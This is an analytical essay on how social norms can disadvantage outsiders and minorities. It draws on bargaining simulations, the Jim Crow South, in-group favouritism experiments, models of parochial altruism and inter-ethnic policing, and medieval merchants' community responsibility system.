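Each agent remembers what its last few opponents demanded and usually makes the demand that would do best against them, but occasionally it picks one at random. Half the agents are "dark" and half "light", and the colours matter only because agents keep separate memories of the two kinds.

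Let $h$ be the share of remembered opponents of one colour who demanded 70. A demand for 30 always succeeds, while a demand for 50 fails against those opponents. Asking for 30 is therefore better than asking for 50 when

$$30 > 50(1-h), \quad \text{that is,} \quad h > \tfrac{2}{5}.$$

If an agent remembers twenty encounters, nine opponents who demanded 70 are enough to make it expect less from asking for half than from asking for 30. If it then starts asking for 30, the agents it meets learn that they can demand 70, and a run of bad luck can become a lasting expectation.

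In one run with 50 agents of each colour, each remembering twenty encounters, agents came to share equally with their own colour within 225 periods (an agent plays about once per period), but dark agents demanded 70 from light ones, who accepted 30. In another run, the dark agents again dominated the light ones, who also failed to agree among themselves. Other runs ended in equal sharing between the colours.

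Axtell and colleagues show that equal sharing is the most likely state in the very long run, if memories are long, the population is large enough and random demands are rare. But it may take an extremely long time to emerge. Even with only ten agents of each colour, escapes from class divisions were too rare to study.

A norm of splitting 70–30 wastes nothing, so the total is the same as under equal sharing. Ellickson's hypothesis fits both outcomes equally well. It would fail only in the runs where agents kept quarrelling and left property unclaimed.

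### Why a minority may learn to accept less

In that model, either colour could gain the advantage. The philosopher Justin Bruner found that the odds change when one group is smaller. *Minority (dis)advantage in population games* (Bruner, 2017) uses a similar game, in which two people share 10 and can each demand 4, 5 or 6. A demand becomes more common within a group if it earns more than that group's average, and rarer if it earns less. This rule, the *replicator dynamic*, can represent people copying whoever in their group is doing well.

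When the two groups were the same size, nearly 60% of simulations ended in an equal split, and each group got the larger share in half of the rest. When the minority was 1% of the population, about 62% of simulations ended with its members demanding 4 and the majority demanding 6, while fewer than 7% ended with the reverse.

In the model, nobody is prejudiced and the two groups have the same abilities and wants, but their members meet the other group at different rates. If a minority is a tenth of the population and people meet at random, its members meet the majority in nine encounters out of ten, while majority members meet the minority in only one out of ten. The majority's behavior therefore matters a great deal to the minority, which adapts quickly, while the majority has little reason to adapt and does so slowly.

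Adapting quickly is a disadvantage here because the best early response is cautious. Suppose no norm exists yet, and opponents are equally likely to make each of the three demands. Then the average payoff is 4 for demanding 4, about 3.3 for demanding 5, and 2 for demanding 6. The minority learns to demand 4 first, and the majority then gradually learns to demand 6. Bruner calls this the "cultural red king effect", after a similar effect in biology in which the slower-evolving of two cooperating species benefits more.

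The effect depends on how small the low demand is. Call it $L$, so that the high demand is $10-L$. Against the same random opponents, the low demand yields $L$ for certain, while the high one succeeds a third of the time. The low demand does better than the high one when

$$L > \frac{10-L}{3}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad L > 2.5.$$

This rough threshold agrees well with O'Connor's (2017) simulations in *The Cultural Red King Effect*, which used remembered encounters instead of imitation. Larger groups tended to gain when the low demand was 3, 4 or 4.5. When it was 1 or 2, the minority had a slight advantage, though most of those runs ended in equal splits.

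Risk aversion can reverse that advantage. When the low demand is 2, the high demand of 8 earns more on average against random opponents, about 2.7. But under O'Connor's formula for risk-averse players, a certain 2 is worth about 3.3 and a one-in-three chance of 8 only about 2.2. In the simulations with such players, the majority gained even at this low demand. O'Connor cites evidence that people with fewer assets tend to be more risk-averse, so a poor minority should be especially vulnerable. Unfair norms that people bring from elsewhere also strengthen the effect.

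In some models, the minority's disadvantage disappears or reverses. Bruner found no disadvantage when the same proportion of each group revised its behaviour at a time, because both groups then adapted equally fast. He also tried a game in which people want to meet but the two groups prefer different cafés. A minority of 5% got its favourite café in over 64% of simulations, because its members initially did best by going to the one they preferred. Amadae and Watts (2023), in *Red Queen and Red King Effects in cultural agent-based modeling*, similarly found that majorities do better when conflict is severe and minorities when it is mild. The models therefore show that minorities can lose without anyone wishing them harm, but not that they always lose.

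Besides size, having a longer record of past dealings can also make a group slower to change its behaviour, as in earlier work by Peyton Young that O'Connor discusses. In places like Shasta County, long-established residents who share decades of gossip may be slow to adjust to newcomers, who have to adjust quickly to them.

### A laboratory test

Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019), in *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, tested the effect on 112 people in fourteen sessions, ten online and four in a laboratory. In each session, the experimenters secretly divided eight participants into a majority of six and a minority of two. In each of 100 rounds, each minority member played against a randomly chosen majority member, so majority members played in only about a third of the rounds.

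Players could choose only 4 or 6, and got nothing if both chose 6. Nobody knew there were groups, so group loyalty could not affect the result. Each participant received $7 plus their average payoff, in dollars, from five randomly selected rounds.

In the first twenty rounds, the minority and the majority chose 4 about equally often. In the last twenty, the minority chose it 69% of the time and the majority 50%. The minority chose it more often than the majority in nine of the fourteen sessions.

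This result is encouraging for the theory but is not strong evidence. The p-value is 0.04, so if group size made no difference, a gap this large in the predicted direction would arise by chance about 4% of the time. A test for a gap in either direction would give about 8%. Mohseni and colleagues call the result suggestive because they had too few sessions to detect an effect of this size reliably. They also ruled out equal splits, because people in laboratories are strongly drawn to fairness. The experiment therefore shows how people may learn to divide things unequally when they have to, but not whether they would do so if they could take half each.

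### Nosy norms

The unequal norms in these models mostly leave total welfare unchanged, but a majority can also impose a norm that reduces it. McAdams, in *The origin, development, and regulation of norms*, bases his theory on the desire for esteem, which others can sometimes withhold without giving anything up. A majority can therefore impose what he calls "nosy" norms, under which its mild preference about how other people live prevails over a minority's strong one.

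Suppose ten people in a village of 100 play music on Sundays, which is worth 20 to each of them. The other 90 slightly dislike it, and each would be 1 better off without it. The music is worth 200 in total and silence only 90, so the norm that maximizes welfare would allow the music. But if the disapproval of each of the 90 makes a player 0.3 worse off, their combined disapproval makes him 27 worse off, which is more than the music is worth to him. The players stop, and the village is 110 worse off.

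This happens because villagers lose nothing by expressing disapproval. If each lost 2 by expressing it, nobody would do it to gain 1, and only people with strong feelings would try to enforce a norm. Good information makes the problem worse. As McAdams and Rasmusen point out, people can escape disapproval by misbehaving in secret, but this is difficult where everybody gossips. McAdams suggests that laws protecting privacy can weaken norms for this reason.

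A close-knit group might still become tolerant if most members had some habit that others disliked. Members who play music could then overlook a neighbour's noisy dogs in return for the neighbour overlooking their music. This works less well for a religious or sexual minority whose members are disadvantaged by the same norm all their lives. Ellickson's way of measuring costs could also miss their loss, because being allowed to live as one likes has no market price.

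### How widely must power be spread?

Ellickson can reply that his hypothesis applies only where power is widely spread, which excludes the worst cases. That condition probably excludes Orma marriages in the 1970s, when young men needed their elders' cattle and families could marry off a daughter against her will.

But the condition doesn't exclude the disadvantaged minorities in the models, because power can be equal between any two members and still be unequal between a large section of the group and a small one. Every person in Bruner's simulations has the same resources and the same ability to refuse a deal, and someone who plays music can disapprove of a neighbour as easily as the neighbour can disapprove of him.

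A better reply for Ellickson is that the agents in these models aren't close-knit. They remember what people of each kind demanded but not who demanded it, and they can't gossip, punish anyone or owe favours. A landowner in Shasta County who kept getting the smaller share could even things up in other dealings. But this doesn't help someone who gets the smaller share in every kind of dealing because of sex, age or colour.

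The Orma's grazing rules suggest that when a weaker party is strong enough to resist, the stronger one may turn to the police. In the early 1960s, the elders of settled families reserved a small area around their village for their own herds in the wet season, and nomads who strayed onto it almost always left when asked. By 1985 the area extended a day's walk in every direction and was closed to outsiders all year. Many nomads no longer accepted the rule, so the local chief had his police arrest trespassers. *Transforming Institutions among Pastoralists* describes a similar struggle among the Samburu, another Kenyan herding people, in which the change from shared to private land depended on the relative power of social groups. Ellickson's hypothesis doesn't cover disputes in which one side can call the police, just as it doesn't cover the guilds' use of the courts.

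If every section of a group must have roughly equal power, few real groups qualify. Shasta County would be excluded because of its ranchette owners, and the Wildberg guild because of the women who spun for it. A looser condition would include these groups, but then the hypothesis would cover many groups in which some members regularly get the smaller share. The whaling captains came closer to equality than most groups, since any of them might reach a whale first one day and second the next. But they were only a small part of the whaling population, and the sailors who rowed the boats had to follow their orders.

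## How loyalty within a group turns against others

The outsiders described so far lost mainly because members ignored their losses. The ten members who preferred norm B would have been just as happy with their gain if it had hurt nobody. But members of some groups give up money to keep other people down, and they punish fellow members who won't join in.

*Parochialism* means cooperating with or protecting one's own group more than other groups, and it doesn't require hostility. A farmer who lends tools only to his neighbours is parochial, even though he wishes strangers no harm. It is less clear whether the ties that sustain good norms within a group also make its members hostile to outsiders.

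### Esteem and group status

Richard McAdams thinks that loyalty within a group often turns against outsiders. His *Cooperation and Conflict* (1995) starts from evidence that people cooperate more than their material interests can explain. In one set of experiments, strangers decided whether to give up money for the benefit of others. Ten minutes of discussion raised cooperation from 34% to 69% when the benefits went to people in the discussion, but lowered it slightly, from 33% to 31%, when the benefits went to a group in another room. Some subjects told each other that it would be best if their own group kept its money and the other group gave. A general concern for other people would not produce this pattern.

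McAdams's explanation builds on the desire for esteem and has four steps:

1. Members of a group admire those who do something for it, and people care most about the opinion of those who know them.
2. Members will therefore make sacrifices for the group in order to earn esteem, even if they get nothing else in return.
3. Strangers know little about a person beyond visible traits such as race, so they judge him partly by what they think of others with the same trait. He gains when the standing of those people rises, and the group rewards members who help to raise it.
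4. General social status is relative. A group can rise by achieving something, but it can also rise by pushing another group down.

The first two steps explain how neighbours get each other to control their cattle. Only the last two introduce hostility, and the fourth is the weakest. McAdams calls the connection between cooperation and conflict "inevitable", but he also describes a case without conflict. If one university is proud of its football team and another of its academic results, both can be satisfied. One group's gain becomes another's loss only if the groups compare themselves on the same scale.

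Shasta County's ranchers may have been fighting over rank when they opposed proposals to close the range. Ellickson found that closure would have made little material difference to them, and he concluded that they saw it as "a conspicuous kick in the teeth". McAdams thinks their opponents were fighting over rank too. If so, people whose norms settled cattle trespass disputes with little effort or expense were also spending time and money on a political contest over status.

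### Jim Crow norms

McAdams's main example is the Jim Crow South, where white people kept black people in an inferior position by law, violence and custom from the late nineteenth century until the civil rights movement of the 1950s and 1960s. Many of these customs were norms in the sense used here. White people refused to call black acquaintances "Mr." or "Mrs." and made them use the back door. In one town, white postal workers crossed out these titles on envelopes addressed to black residents.

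The economist Gary Becker explained discrimination as a taste for avoiding contact with another race. McAdams argues that this fits the South badly. White families let black nannies raise their children, while white workers refused to have black colleagues of the same rank. They avoided contact that implied equality, but often welcomed it when it implied their superiority. In *Richard Epstein and Discrimination Law*, McAdams (2009) adds a more recent example from Ian Ayres's research on car sales. Salespeople offered black customers worse deals but spent longer negotiating with them, which would be odd if they wanted to avoid contact.

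White people policed one another, which a taste for avoiding black people also fails to explain. Those who treated black people with respect risked insults, ostracism and the loss of their customers. A National Guardsman who bayoneted a white man trying to drag a black prisoner out of custody could never keep a job in that town afterwards. Northerners who came to do business usually adopted the local customs because their social lives and incomes depended on white neighbours.

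McAdams treats white status as a benefit that every white person in the area enjoyed, whether or not he helped maintain it. Each could gain by hiring the best worker regardless of race, or by being polite to Black people, while others did the discriminating. Fear of losing other white people's esteem discouraged this, particularly in small towns where all the white residents knew or knew of each other. Most people also belonged to several circles of friends, so the pressure could spread from one circle to another. The close ties and good gossip that Ellickson's hypothesis requires would make a group better at enforcing such norms.

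The theory predicts that white people with little status of their own will discriminate more, because they have few other ways to gain it. It also predicts harsher discrimination where the black population is larger, since keeping down a larger group raises one's relative position more. McAdams cites evidence for both patterns, but other explanations could also account for them. Poorer white workers may have feared competition for jobs, and a large black population would have threatened white control of elections if it could vote.

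Jim Crow's implications for Ellickson's hypothesis are unclear. Lynching plainly violated the foundational rules that he takes as given, so he can exclude the system as a whole, but the rules of etiquette are harder to exclude. If status counts as welfare, these rules may have maximized the total welfare of white members, not counting black residents. If only market values count, as Ellickson prefers, white people were giving up profitable dealings for nothing, and the norms seem to contradict the hypothesis. But segregation also protected some white workers from competition, so even this is uncertain.

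### Why competition may not end discrimination

Becker expected competition to erode discrimination. An employer with no taste for discrimination could hire capable black workers that other employers had rejected, produce more cheaply and take his rivals' customers. McAdams replies with a model of caste by the economist George Akerlof, in which people refuse to deal with anyone who breaks caste rules.

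Suppose an employer would make $300 a month more by hiring the best applicant, who is black. He has 100 customers, each worth $10 a month to him, and a fraction $b$ of them would leave if he hired her. If he can't replace them, hiring her pays only when

$$300 > 1000b, \quad \text{that is,} \quad b < 0.3.$$

If he would also pay $100 a month to keep his friends' good opinion, hiring her pays only when

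$$300 > 1000b + 100, \quad \text{that is,} \quad b < 0.2.$$

A boycott by a fifth of his customers is then enough to stop him, even if he and the other customers are indifferent to race. In Akerlof's version, the employer can find new trading partners, but this takes time, and he bargains from a weaker position while he looks.

Some customers may boycott employers who discriminate. If a tenth of an employer's customers would leave unless he hired the applicant, discriminating costs him another $100, and the threshold goes back up to 0.3. McAdams doubts that such counter-boycotts would usually be strong enough, because white people were a large majority and had most of the money.

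Akerlof did not explain why customers would join a boycott when they also lose something by leaving a good shop. McAdams fills this gap in the model by arguing that boycotters earn esteem from other members of the group. This explanation works only if others notice who still shops there.

Discrimination can also survive without boycotts. Business partners often come to trust each other over dinner or at a club, so a norm that separates only social life will still cost the excluded group money. An employer who thinks two applicants are equally good loses nothing by always choosing the white applicant, so competition gives him no reason to stop.

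Richard Epstein, a libertarian law professor, objected that Jim Crow depended on force, in a reply that McAdams quotes: "Coercion is always the main event; status production is the side show." Robert Cooter, who is optimistic about merchants' norms, also thinks Jim Crow norms probably needed legislation to support them, because each white employer had a reason to cheat. McAdams concedes that norms alone could not have produced segregation on that scale, but argues that a milder form could persist without violence or segregation laws. In his model, a discriminatory norm can survive competition, but the model can't show how much of the discrimination in the South would have survived without the laws and violence, because law, violence and custom were all working at once.

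### Discrimination as theft

Economists argue that theft is wasteful even if the thief gains exactly what the owner loses, because the thief spends resources on burglar's tools and the owner spends them on locks. McAdams thinks discrimination is wasteful for the same reason.

Suppose an employer gives up $100 of profit by rejecting the best applicant. He gains status worth $150 to him, while she loses the same amount of status and has to take a job that pays $80 less. He is $50 better off, so he has no reason to stop. The gain and loss in status cancel out, leaving them $180 worse off in total. If she then spends $40 defending her standing, the total loss rises to $220. McAdams argues that victims' responses can cost far more than this. They may retaliate, look down on some third group, or give up on an education they expect employers to ignore.

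He suggests three ways in which a law against discrimination can reduce the waste:

- It makes the most effective forms of discrimination more expensive. Refusing to hire someone insults him and also makes him poorer, in a society that respects wealth.
- It puts people of different races in the same workplaces and neighbourhoods. Someone who belongs to a mixed group loses status himself when others look down on part of it.
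- It undermines the excuses. People rarely admit that they are discriminating for the sake of status, and it is harder to call segregation natural once a majority has voted to ban it.

Epstein (1992), in *Forbidden Grounds*, argued for repealing the laws against employment discrimination. He believed these laws set groups against one another, restrict freedom of choice and force employers into inefficient practices. According to McAdams, Epstein thought competition had already greatly reduced discrimination and that much of what remained served defensible purposes. He also pointed out that a worker needs only one job, so it may not matter much if some employers turn him away.

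That last argument depends on how many employers discriminate. Law & Liberty's *Richard Epstein's Imperfect Understanding of Antidiscrimination Law* replies that a minority can achieve economic equality if discriminators are a small part of the market, but that legal intervention is justified where they dominate it. Akerlof's model makes this concern more serious, because even unprejudiced employers may discriminate if they fear a boycott.

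Epstein also distinguishes force from a refusal to deal. He argues that a rejected applicant keeps his "life, limb, and possession", so the government should not interfere. McAdams (1994), in *Epstein on His Own Grounds*, replies using Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher whom Epstein cites to support limiting government to the control of force and fraud. Hobbes considered competition for honour one of the three main causes of war, and thought that men would fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". He counted refusing to employy someone as counsel among the ways of dishonouring him. This is a good reply to Epstein's use of Hobbes, but as a defence of anti-discrimination law it would justify too much regulation. Hobbes wanted a ruler with almost unlimited power, and the same reasoning would let the state regulate any insult that might start a fight.

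The theft analogy is more useful because it offers something to measure. McAdams accepts that the laws are efficient only if they save more than they cost to administer, and that people may switch to other ways of asserting superiority. He thinks people will not switch completely, and compares the laws to early laws against theft, which were worth having even though they left some kinds of fraud legal.

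McAdams's argument also depends on why people discriminate. If employers use race as a convenient but imperfect guide to productivity, the main harm may be that members of the disfavoured group stop investing in skills. That would justify protecting the group or subsidizing its training, but not the ban on discrimination against white people. The status theory supports a ban that protects everybody, since retaliation is also wasteful. In 2009 McAdams conceded that nobody had yet worked out the economic model for anything except race. By then Jacob Gersen had tested the model using discrimination complaints from different industries, and had found support for it for race but not for sex.

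### Whose losses do people punish?

Segregation had a long history, so we can't use it to determine whether belonging to a group is enough to make people hostile. Experiments can come closer to answering this question by changing who is grouped with whom and holding the rest of the situation constant.

Science Update's *In-Group Altruism* (2006) describes an experiment that a Swiss team led by the economist Ernst Fehr ran with tribes in Papua New Guinea. One person could divide money fairly or unfairly with another, and a third could then pay to punish the divider. The team varied which of the three came from the same group. Punishers protected victims who belonged to their own group much more than other victims, whichever group the offender came from. Offenders expected leniency when the punisher came from their own group, and they behaved unfairly more often in those cases.

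Outsiders would be worse off in such a society even if nobody hated them, because people would know that cheating a stranger carries a milder penalty than cheating a neighbour. But the tribes differed in many ways besides membership, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of belonging to a group.

The Swiss army offered a cleaner test because it randomly assigns new officers to platoons for a four-week course. In *The Impact of Group Membership on Cooperation and Norm Enforcement* (2006), Goette, Huffman and Meier studied 228 of these officers in the third week. The platoons weren't competing for anything, and each had much the same mix of people. About 80% of the officers already knew somebody in another platoon, but they spent most of their limited free time with their own platoon.

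In the first experiment, 116 officers played in pairs. Each had 20 points and could keep them or pass them all to the other player, who would receive double. If both passed their points, each ended up with 40, but a selfish player would always keep his. 69% of officers passed their points when they knew that their partner came from their own platoon, compared with 50% when he came from another.

With 58 officers in each condition, the gap amounts to about 11 people, so its exact size is uncertain. The officers also expected 57% of their own platoon to cooperate, but only 41% of another platoon. Once Goette and colleagues accounted for these expectations, platoon membership made little further difference. The officers may therefore have trusted outsiders less, rather than cared less about them.

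In the second experiment, the other 112 officers acted as bystanders. Each had 70 points and could spend up to ten to punish one of the players, who lost three points for each one spent. The bystanders punished players from their own platoon as harshly as players from other platoons. But when a player kept his points, they punished him more harshly if his victim came from their own platoon. Three weeks together had thus produced the same bias as in Papua New Guinea, with no sign that the officers wanted to hurt outsiders.

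Groups with a longer history may behave differently. Goette and colleagues cite a study by Peter Kollock in which members of American college fraternities did punish outsiders vindictively. But the students had chosen their fraternities, so the groups may have attracted different kinds of people. The study also used a hypothetical game.

### Helping members without hurting outsiders

People in a contest between groups often can't help their own side without hurting the other. A soldier who fights bravely does both, so his courage doesn't show which he wanted to do. In 2008, Nir Halevy, Gary Bornstein and Lilach Sagiv designed a game that separates the two motives. Two groups of three play against each other. Each player gets ten tokens and can keep each one or put it into either of two pools.

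| What the player does with a token | He gets | Each of his two teammates gets | Each of the three outsiders gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keeps it** | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Puts it in the within-group pool** | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Puts it in the between-group pool** | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Both pools cost the player 1 and raise his group's total from 2 to 3. The only difference is that the between-group pool also takes 3 from the outsiders. A player who just wants to help his teammates therefore has no reason to use it, but one who wants his group to come out ahead does, because it widens the average gap between the groups by 2 instead of 1.

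Players put almost everything they contributed into the within-group pool. Letting teammates talk beforehand made them more generous to one another but no more willing to harm the other side. These results are hard to reconcile with McAdams's account, because a player who cared about relative status should have used the between-group pool. McAdams relies partly on older experiments in which people assigned to arbitrary groups chose to widen the gap between the groups, even when that reduced their own group's total. But those people were usually dividing rewards among others, so they gave up nothing themselves.

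The wider evidence also points towards favouritism more than hostility. Daniel Balliet, Junhui Wu and Carsten De Dreu combined 212 results in a 2014 meta-analysis and found that people cooperated more with their own group by about a third of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect. The effect was larger when players depended on each other's choices than when one gave money to another. It came mainly from people treating members better than strangers of no known group, rather than from treating outsiders worse than those strangers.

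In 2021 Angelo Romano and colleagues reported a similar game played by 18,411 people in 42 nations. Partners came from the player's own country, another country or an unidentified one. People cooperated more with compatriots, and the difference was similar across nations. It was also similar whether or not others could see people's choices. Compatriots are mostly strangers, so people evidently don't need close ties to favor their own group.

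### When groups compete

Competition can turn favouritism into hostility. *Group Membership, Competition, and Altruistic versus Antisocial Punishment* (Goette, Huffman and colleagues, 2010) reports experiments with 525 Swiss officers, whose platoons competed in some of the experiments. Without competition, the officers behaved much as they had in 2006. When their platoons competed, they cooperated even more within them, and bystanders punished outsiders harder, even when the outsider had cooperated.

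Each punishment point cost the bystander one of his own points, and the competition did not change what anyone could earn by punishing. The officers were therefore paying to hurt people who had done nothing wrong, and they made no money by doing so. The platoons had existed for less than a month, so this behavior does not require a long history of grievances.

Goette and colleagues agree with Halevy's group that competition doesn't make people less cooperative out of a wish to harm outsiders. In their experiments, hostility toward outsiders appeared only in punishment. People who put money into a pool may be thinking mainly about their teammates, but they have to think about a rival when deciding whether to punish him. An experiment that offers only one of these choices can easily miss or exaggerate the hostility.

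Competition also helps explain why the same groups can be enemies in one place and friends in another. Goette and colleagues cite research on the Chewa and the Tumbuka, two peoples who live on both sides of the border between Malawi and Zambia. They are adversaries in Malawi but get on well in Zambia because, according to the research, they compete more for political power in Malawi.

Close-knit groups may also be especially prone to hostility. Some people in experiments pay to punish those who cooperate, and Goette and colleagues report that this is most common in societies with close-knit social networks. They suggest that people there may see everyone outside the network as a competitor. This is only a correlation across societies that differ in many other ways, but it is the opposite of what we would expect if close ties made people considerate in general.

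These games are short, and most are anonymous. This helps show what people want when nobody is watching, but it removes most of what McAdams thinks makes groups dangerous. The Swiss officers got their money by post after the course ended and never learned who they had played against. A bystander could not win his platoon's admiration by punishing an outsider, or lose it by refusing. The 2006 result therefore shows that membership alone did not make officers vindictive, but it is little evidence of what happens in a town where people who refuse to discriminate lose their friends. Lasting groups can also become less hostile as their members trade with and marry outsiders, and a single session in an auditorium can't reproduce that either.

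### Parochial altruism and war

Natural selection doesn't easily explain why people make sacrifices to help their group, because those who make none benefit too. Sacrifices made to hurt outsiders are just as hard to explain. In a 2007 model, Jung-Kyoo Choi and Samuel Bowles proposed that the two tendencies could have evolved together through war, although neither would have survived alone.

People in the model inherit two traits. They are either altruists, who bear costs to help their group, or selfish, and they are either tolerant or parochial. Tolerant people can gain from peaceful dealings with other groups, while parochial people give up those gains and make hostilities more likely. Only parochial altruists fight, since tolerant people don't want to and selfish people won't take the risk. The group with more fighters usually wins, and its members' descendants replace the losers who die.

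A much simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how war could make up for the cost of fighting. Suppose that there are two groups of ten. One has eight parochial altruists and the other has two, so they make up half of the population. Everybody else has 10% more children because they avoid the costs. If there is no war, the parochial altruists' share in the next generation falls to

$$\frac{8 + 2}{(8 + 2.2) + (2 + 8.8)} = \frac{10}{21} \approx 48\%.$$

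If there is a war and the first group's children replace the second's, the share rises to

$$\frac{8}{8 + 2.2} \approx 78\%.$$

If a war happens with probability $q$, the expected share stays above a half when

$$0.476(1-q) + 0.784q > 0.5, \quad \text{that is,} \quad q > 0.08 \text{ or so.}$$

One war in about thirteen generations would be enough. But if each group had started with five parochial altruists, their share would have fallen to 48% whichever group won. War favours parochial altruists only if groups differ in how many they have, and people who move or marry between groups reduce those differences.

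Choi and Bowles's simulations tended to settle into one of two states. In one, most people were tolerant and selfish, and wars were rare. In the other, parochial altruists were common and wars were frequent. The result depends on assumptions about prehistoric life that are hard to check, including how often groups fought, how many people died in the fighting and how much the groups intermarried. In the model, people inherit their willingness to help and to fight, though real people could have learned either from their neighbours.

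Goette and colleagues think that their experiments with competing platoons fit models of this kind, in which scarcity makes people willing to attack rival groups even when doing so harms themselves. The experiments do fit, but people may simply get angry at whoever stands between them and winning, which would also explain the results. In the peaceful state of the simulations, people traded with outsiders and seldom fought them, but they also did little for one another.

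## What protects outsiders

Outsiders can be fairly safe among people who care nothing for them if those people would lose something by harming them. An offender's own group may punish him, or his neighbours may be held liable for what he did. He may lose a customer, or a court may order him to pay damages. These protections work only for outsiders who already have something, such as a group of their own or goods to sell.

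### Groups that punish their own offenders

In 1996 the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin modelled two ethnic groups whose members sometimes deal with each other. At each meeting, each person can cooperate or cheat. Members know the records of people in their own group, but they can't tell members of the other group apart. Someone cheated by an outsider therefore knows which group the culprit belongs to, but not who he is.

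Fearon and Laitin found that such groups can keep the peace in two ways. In a *spiral equilibrium*, everyone expects a quarrel between two people to spread rapidly to others in both groups, and fear of this deters misconduct. Under *in-group policing*, the victim's group ignores the offence because it expects the offender's own group to identify and punish him.

Both arrangements depend on people caring enough about the future, which a simplified example with invented payoffs can show. Two people who cooperate get 1 each, and two who cheat get nothing. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 1.5, and the victim loses 0.5. A fraction $p$ of each person's meetings are with the other group. Each person values a payoff in the next round at $\delta$ times the same payoff now, so a patient person has a $\delta$ close to 1.

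Suppose the offender's group punishes him for one round, in which he has to cooperate while any fellow member he meets cheats him. He then gets −0.5 instead of 1, but only if he happens to meet a fellow member. He gains 0.5 by cheating an outsider today, so he will stay honest if

$$0.5 \le 1.5\,\delta(1-p).$$

In a spiral, suppose that the two groups never cooperate with each other again. The offender loses 1 at every later meeting with an outsider, so he will stay honest if

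$$0.5 \le \frac{p\,\delta}{1-\delta}.$$

If a fifth of meetings are between the groups, in-group policing requires a $\delta$ of at least 0.42, while the spiral requires at least 0.71. If four-fifths of meetings are between the groups, the spiral requires only 0.38, and one round of policing is too weak to deter anyone. So policing is best suited to groups that mostly keep to themselves, as many close-knit groups do.

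The threat of a spiral also gives a small minority little protection, because members of the majority seldom meet members of the minority. If the minority is a tenth of the population and people meet at random, the spiral deters a member of the majority only if his $\delta$ is at least 0.83, but it deters a member of the minority at 0.36. If the majority policed its own members, a $\delta$ of 0.37 would be enough to deter them.

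Spirals are also dangerous when people make mistakes. Suppose 20 pairs from different groups meet each round, and 1% of these meetings end in a misunderstanding that looks like cheating. A permanent breakdown would begin after five or six rounds on average. With in-group policing, each misunderstanding would lead only to a short punishment for one person.

However, the model shows only that in-group policing can last once everyone expects it, not that a group will start it. A group that has nothing to fear from outsiders has little reason to start. Among the Swiss officers, bystanders punished offenders from their own platoon less when the victim came from another platoon. In the Jim Crow South, white people punished a guardsman for protecting a black prisoner.

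Sometimes a ruler gives a group a reason to treat outsiders well. In the Ottoman Empire, the leaders of recognized Christian and Jewish communities judged many disputes among their members and answered to the sultan for their members' conduct. They had to worry about the sultan as well as their neighbours' revenge.

### Towns that answered for their merchants' debts

Medieval merchants lent money to strangers from distant towns, although no court had power over both lender and borrower and local elites controlled the courts that did exist. The merchants held members of each town jointly liable for one another's debts, which gave the town a reason to police its members. The economic historian Avner Greif calls this the "community responsibility system" in *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*.

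Suppose that a merchant from Pisa borrows money in Florence and goes home without repaying it. The system would work as follows:

1. The lender complains to a court in Florence, which looks at the contract and questions witnesses.
2. If the complaint seems valid, the court seizes the goods of any Pisans in Florence and demands compensation from Pisa.
3. Pisa makes its own inquiry. If it agrees, it fines the borrower and pays Florence.
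4. Florence pays the lender and returns the goods. If Pisa refuses to pay, the two towns stop trading for a time.

Greif models each court as caring only about the welfare of its own town's living members. Let $V$ be the value of future trade with Florence to the Pisans, $K$ the value of their goods in Florence, $x$ the compensation and $C$ the cost of Pisa's inquiry. Pisa will settle a valid claim if

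$$V + K \ge x + C.$$

Suppose a Pisan merchant owes a Florentine 100 florins, Florence adds 5 for the cost of the complaint, and Pisa's inquiry costs another 5. If future trade is worth 400 to Pisa and its merchants have goods worth 60 in Florence, Pisa gives up 110 to protect trade and goods worth 460. It then fines the borrower 110, so he would have done better to repay the 100. The fine deters even an old merchant on his last journey, who no longer cares whether anyone will lend to him. If future trade were worth only 30, Pisa would have 90 at stake and would refuse to pay.

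Florence must also prefer continued trade to keeping the seized goods, or its court would invent debts. When these conditions hold, each court gives strangers a fair hearing to protect its own people. The lender doesn't need to know anything about the borrower's past, or expect to see him again.

Courts could also disagree honestly about whether someone had paid. In 1238 a woman named Beatrice asked the Florentine court to retaliate against Pisa over money she said the heirs of Ubaldo Viscount owed her. Pisa denied the claim, and the court granted her request. Greif explains that the towns had to retaliate in such cases because Florentines could make up claims if Pisa always paid, and Pisa could deny every claim if Florence never retaliated. Retaliation ended after a time even without full compensation, which suggests that the towns cared more about preserving trade than taking revenge.

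Of 44 surviving Florentine commercial treaties from before 1300, 33 mention the system. By 1256, towns with 65% of England's urban population had charters that allowed them to seize goods in this way. The charters of Pontefract (1194) and Leeds (1208) required a member whose default had cost a neighbour his goods to compensate him, or else lose his own property and be expelled. Joint liability thus led groups to police their own members, because a defaulter's neighbours could lose goods too.

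Under this system, students who had neither lent nor borrowed could lose their belongings over a fellow townsman's debt, and students in Bologna were asking for immunity as early as 1155. The system protected only some interests. A Florentine statute of 1325 allowed retaliation for lost goods, extortionate taxes and detention, but not for bodily injuries.

Outsiders also had to prove where the debtor came from. Merchants from one town often travelled and lodged together and witnessed one another's contracts, which helped to identify them. Identifying them became harder as towns grew. At the English fair of St Ives in 1275, the court held some Leicester merchants liable for the debt of Thomas Coventry, and they swore that he had never been one of them. Coventry then turned up, said he was from Leicester, and sued the people who had accused him. They replied that they were from London, which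 was exempt from the court's authority.

Greif thinks the system undermined itself by encouraging trade, which brought more strangers, more disputes and more people who could lie about their home town. Some English merchants turned to a royal register that let them use property as security for a debt. The register has one entry for 1257 and 43 for 1271. Rich merchants also stopped wanting joint liability for debts, because they could borrow on their own reputations and other towns might seize their goods abroad. In 1279 Florence, Venice, Genoa and most of the cities of Tuscany and Lombardy agreed to abolish joint liability for debts. Retaliation over robbery and other abuses of property continued in Italy for centuries, which suited merchants with property abroad.

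London's merchants had obtained an exemption from joint liability in the 1130s, while keeping the right to seize the goods of people from elsewhere. A powerful town could thus use joint liability to protect its own merchants without giving outsiders the same protection.

England abolished the practice for debts in 1275. According to another statute eight years later, merchants were becoming poor because they had no quick way to recover their loans. The state's courts were slow to replace the old system, and more than a third of the London mayor's surviving economic letters from the 1360s still refer to it. Germany had no ruler strong enough to provide a substitute. Merchants there could hire a lord with an army to force a town to pay, and Frankfurt was involved in at least 229 feuds of this kind between 1380 and 1433.

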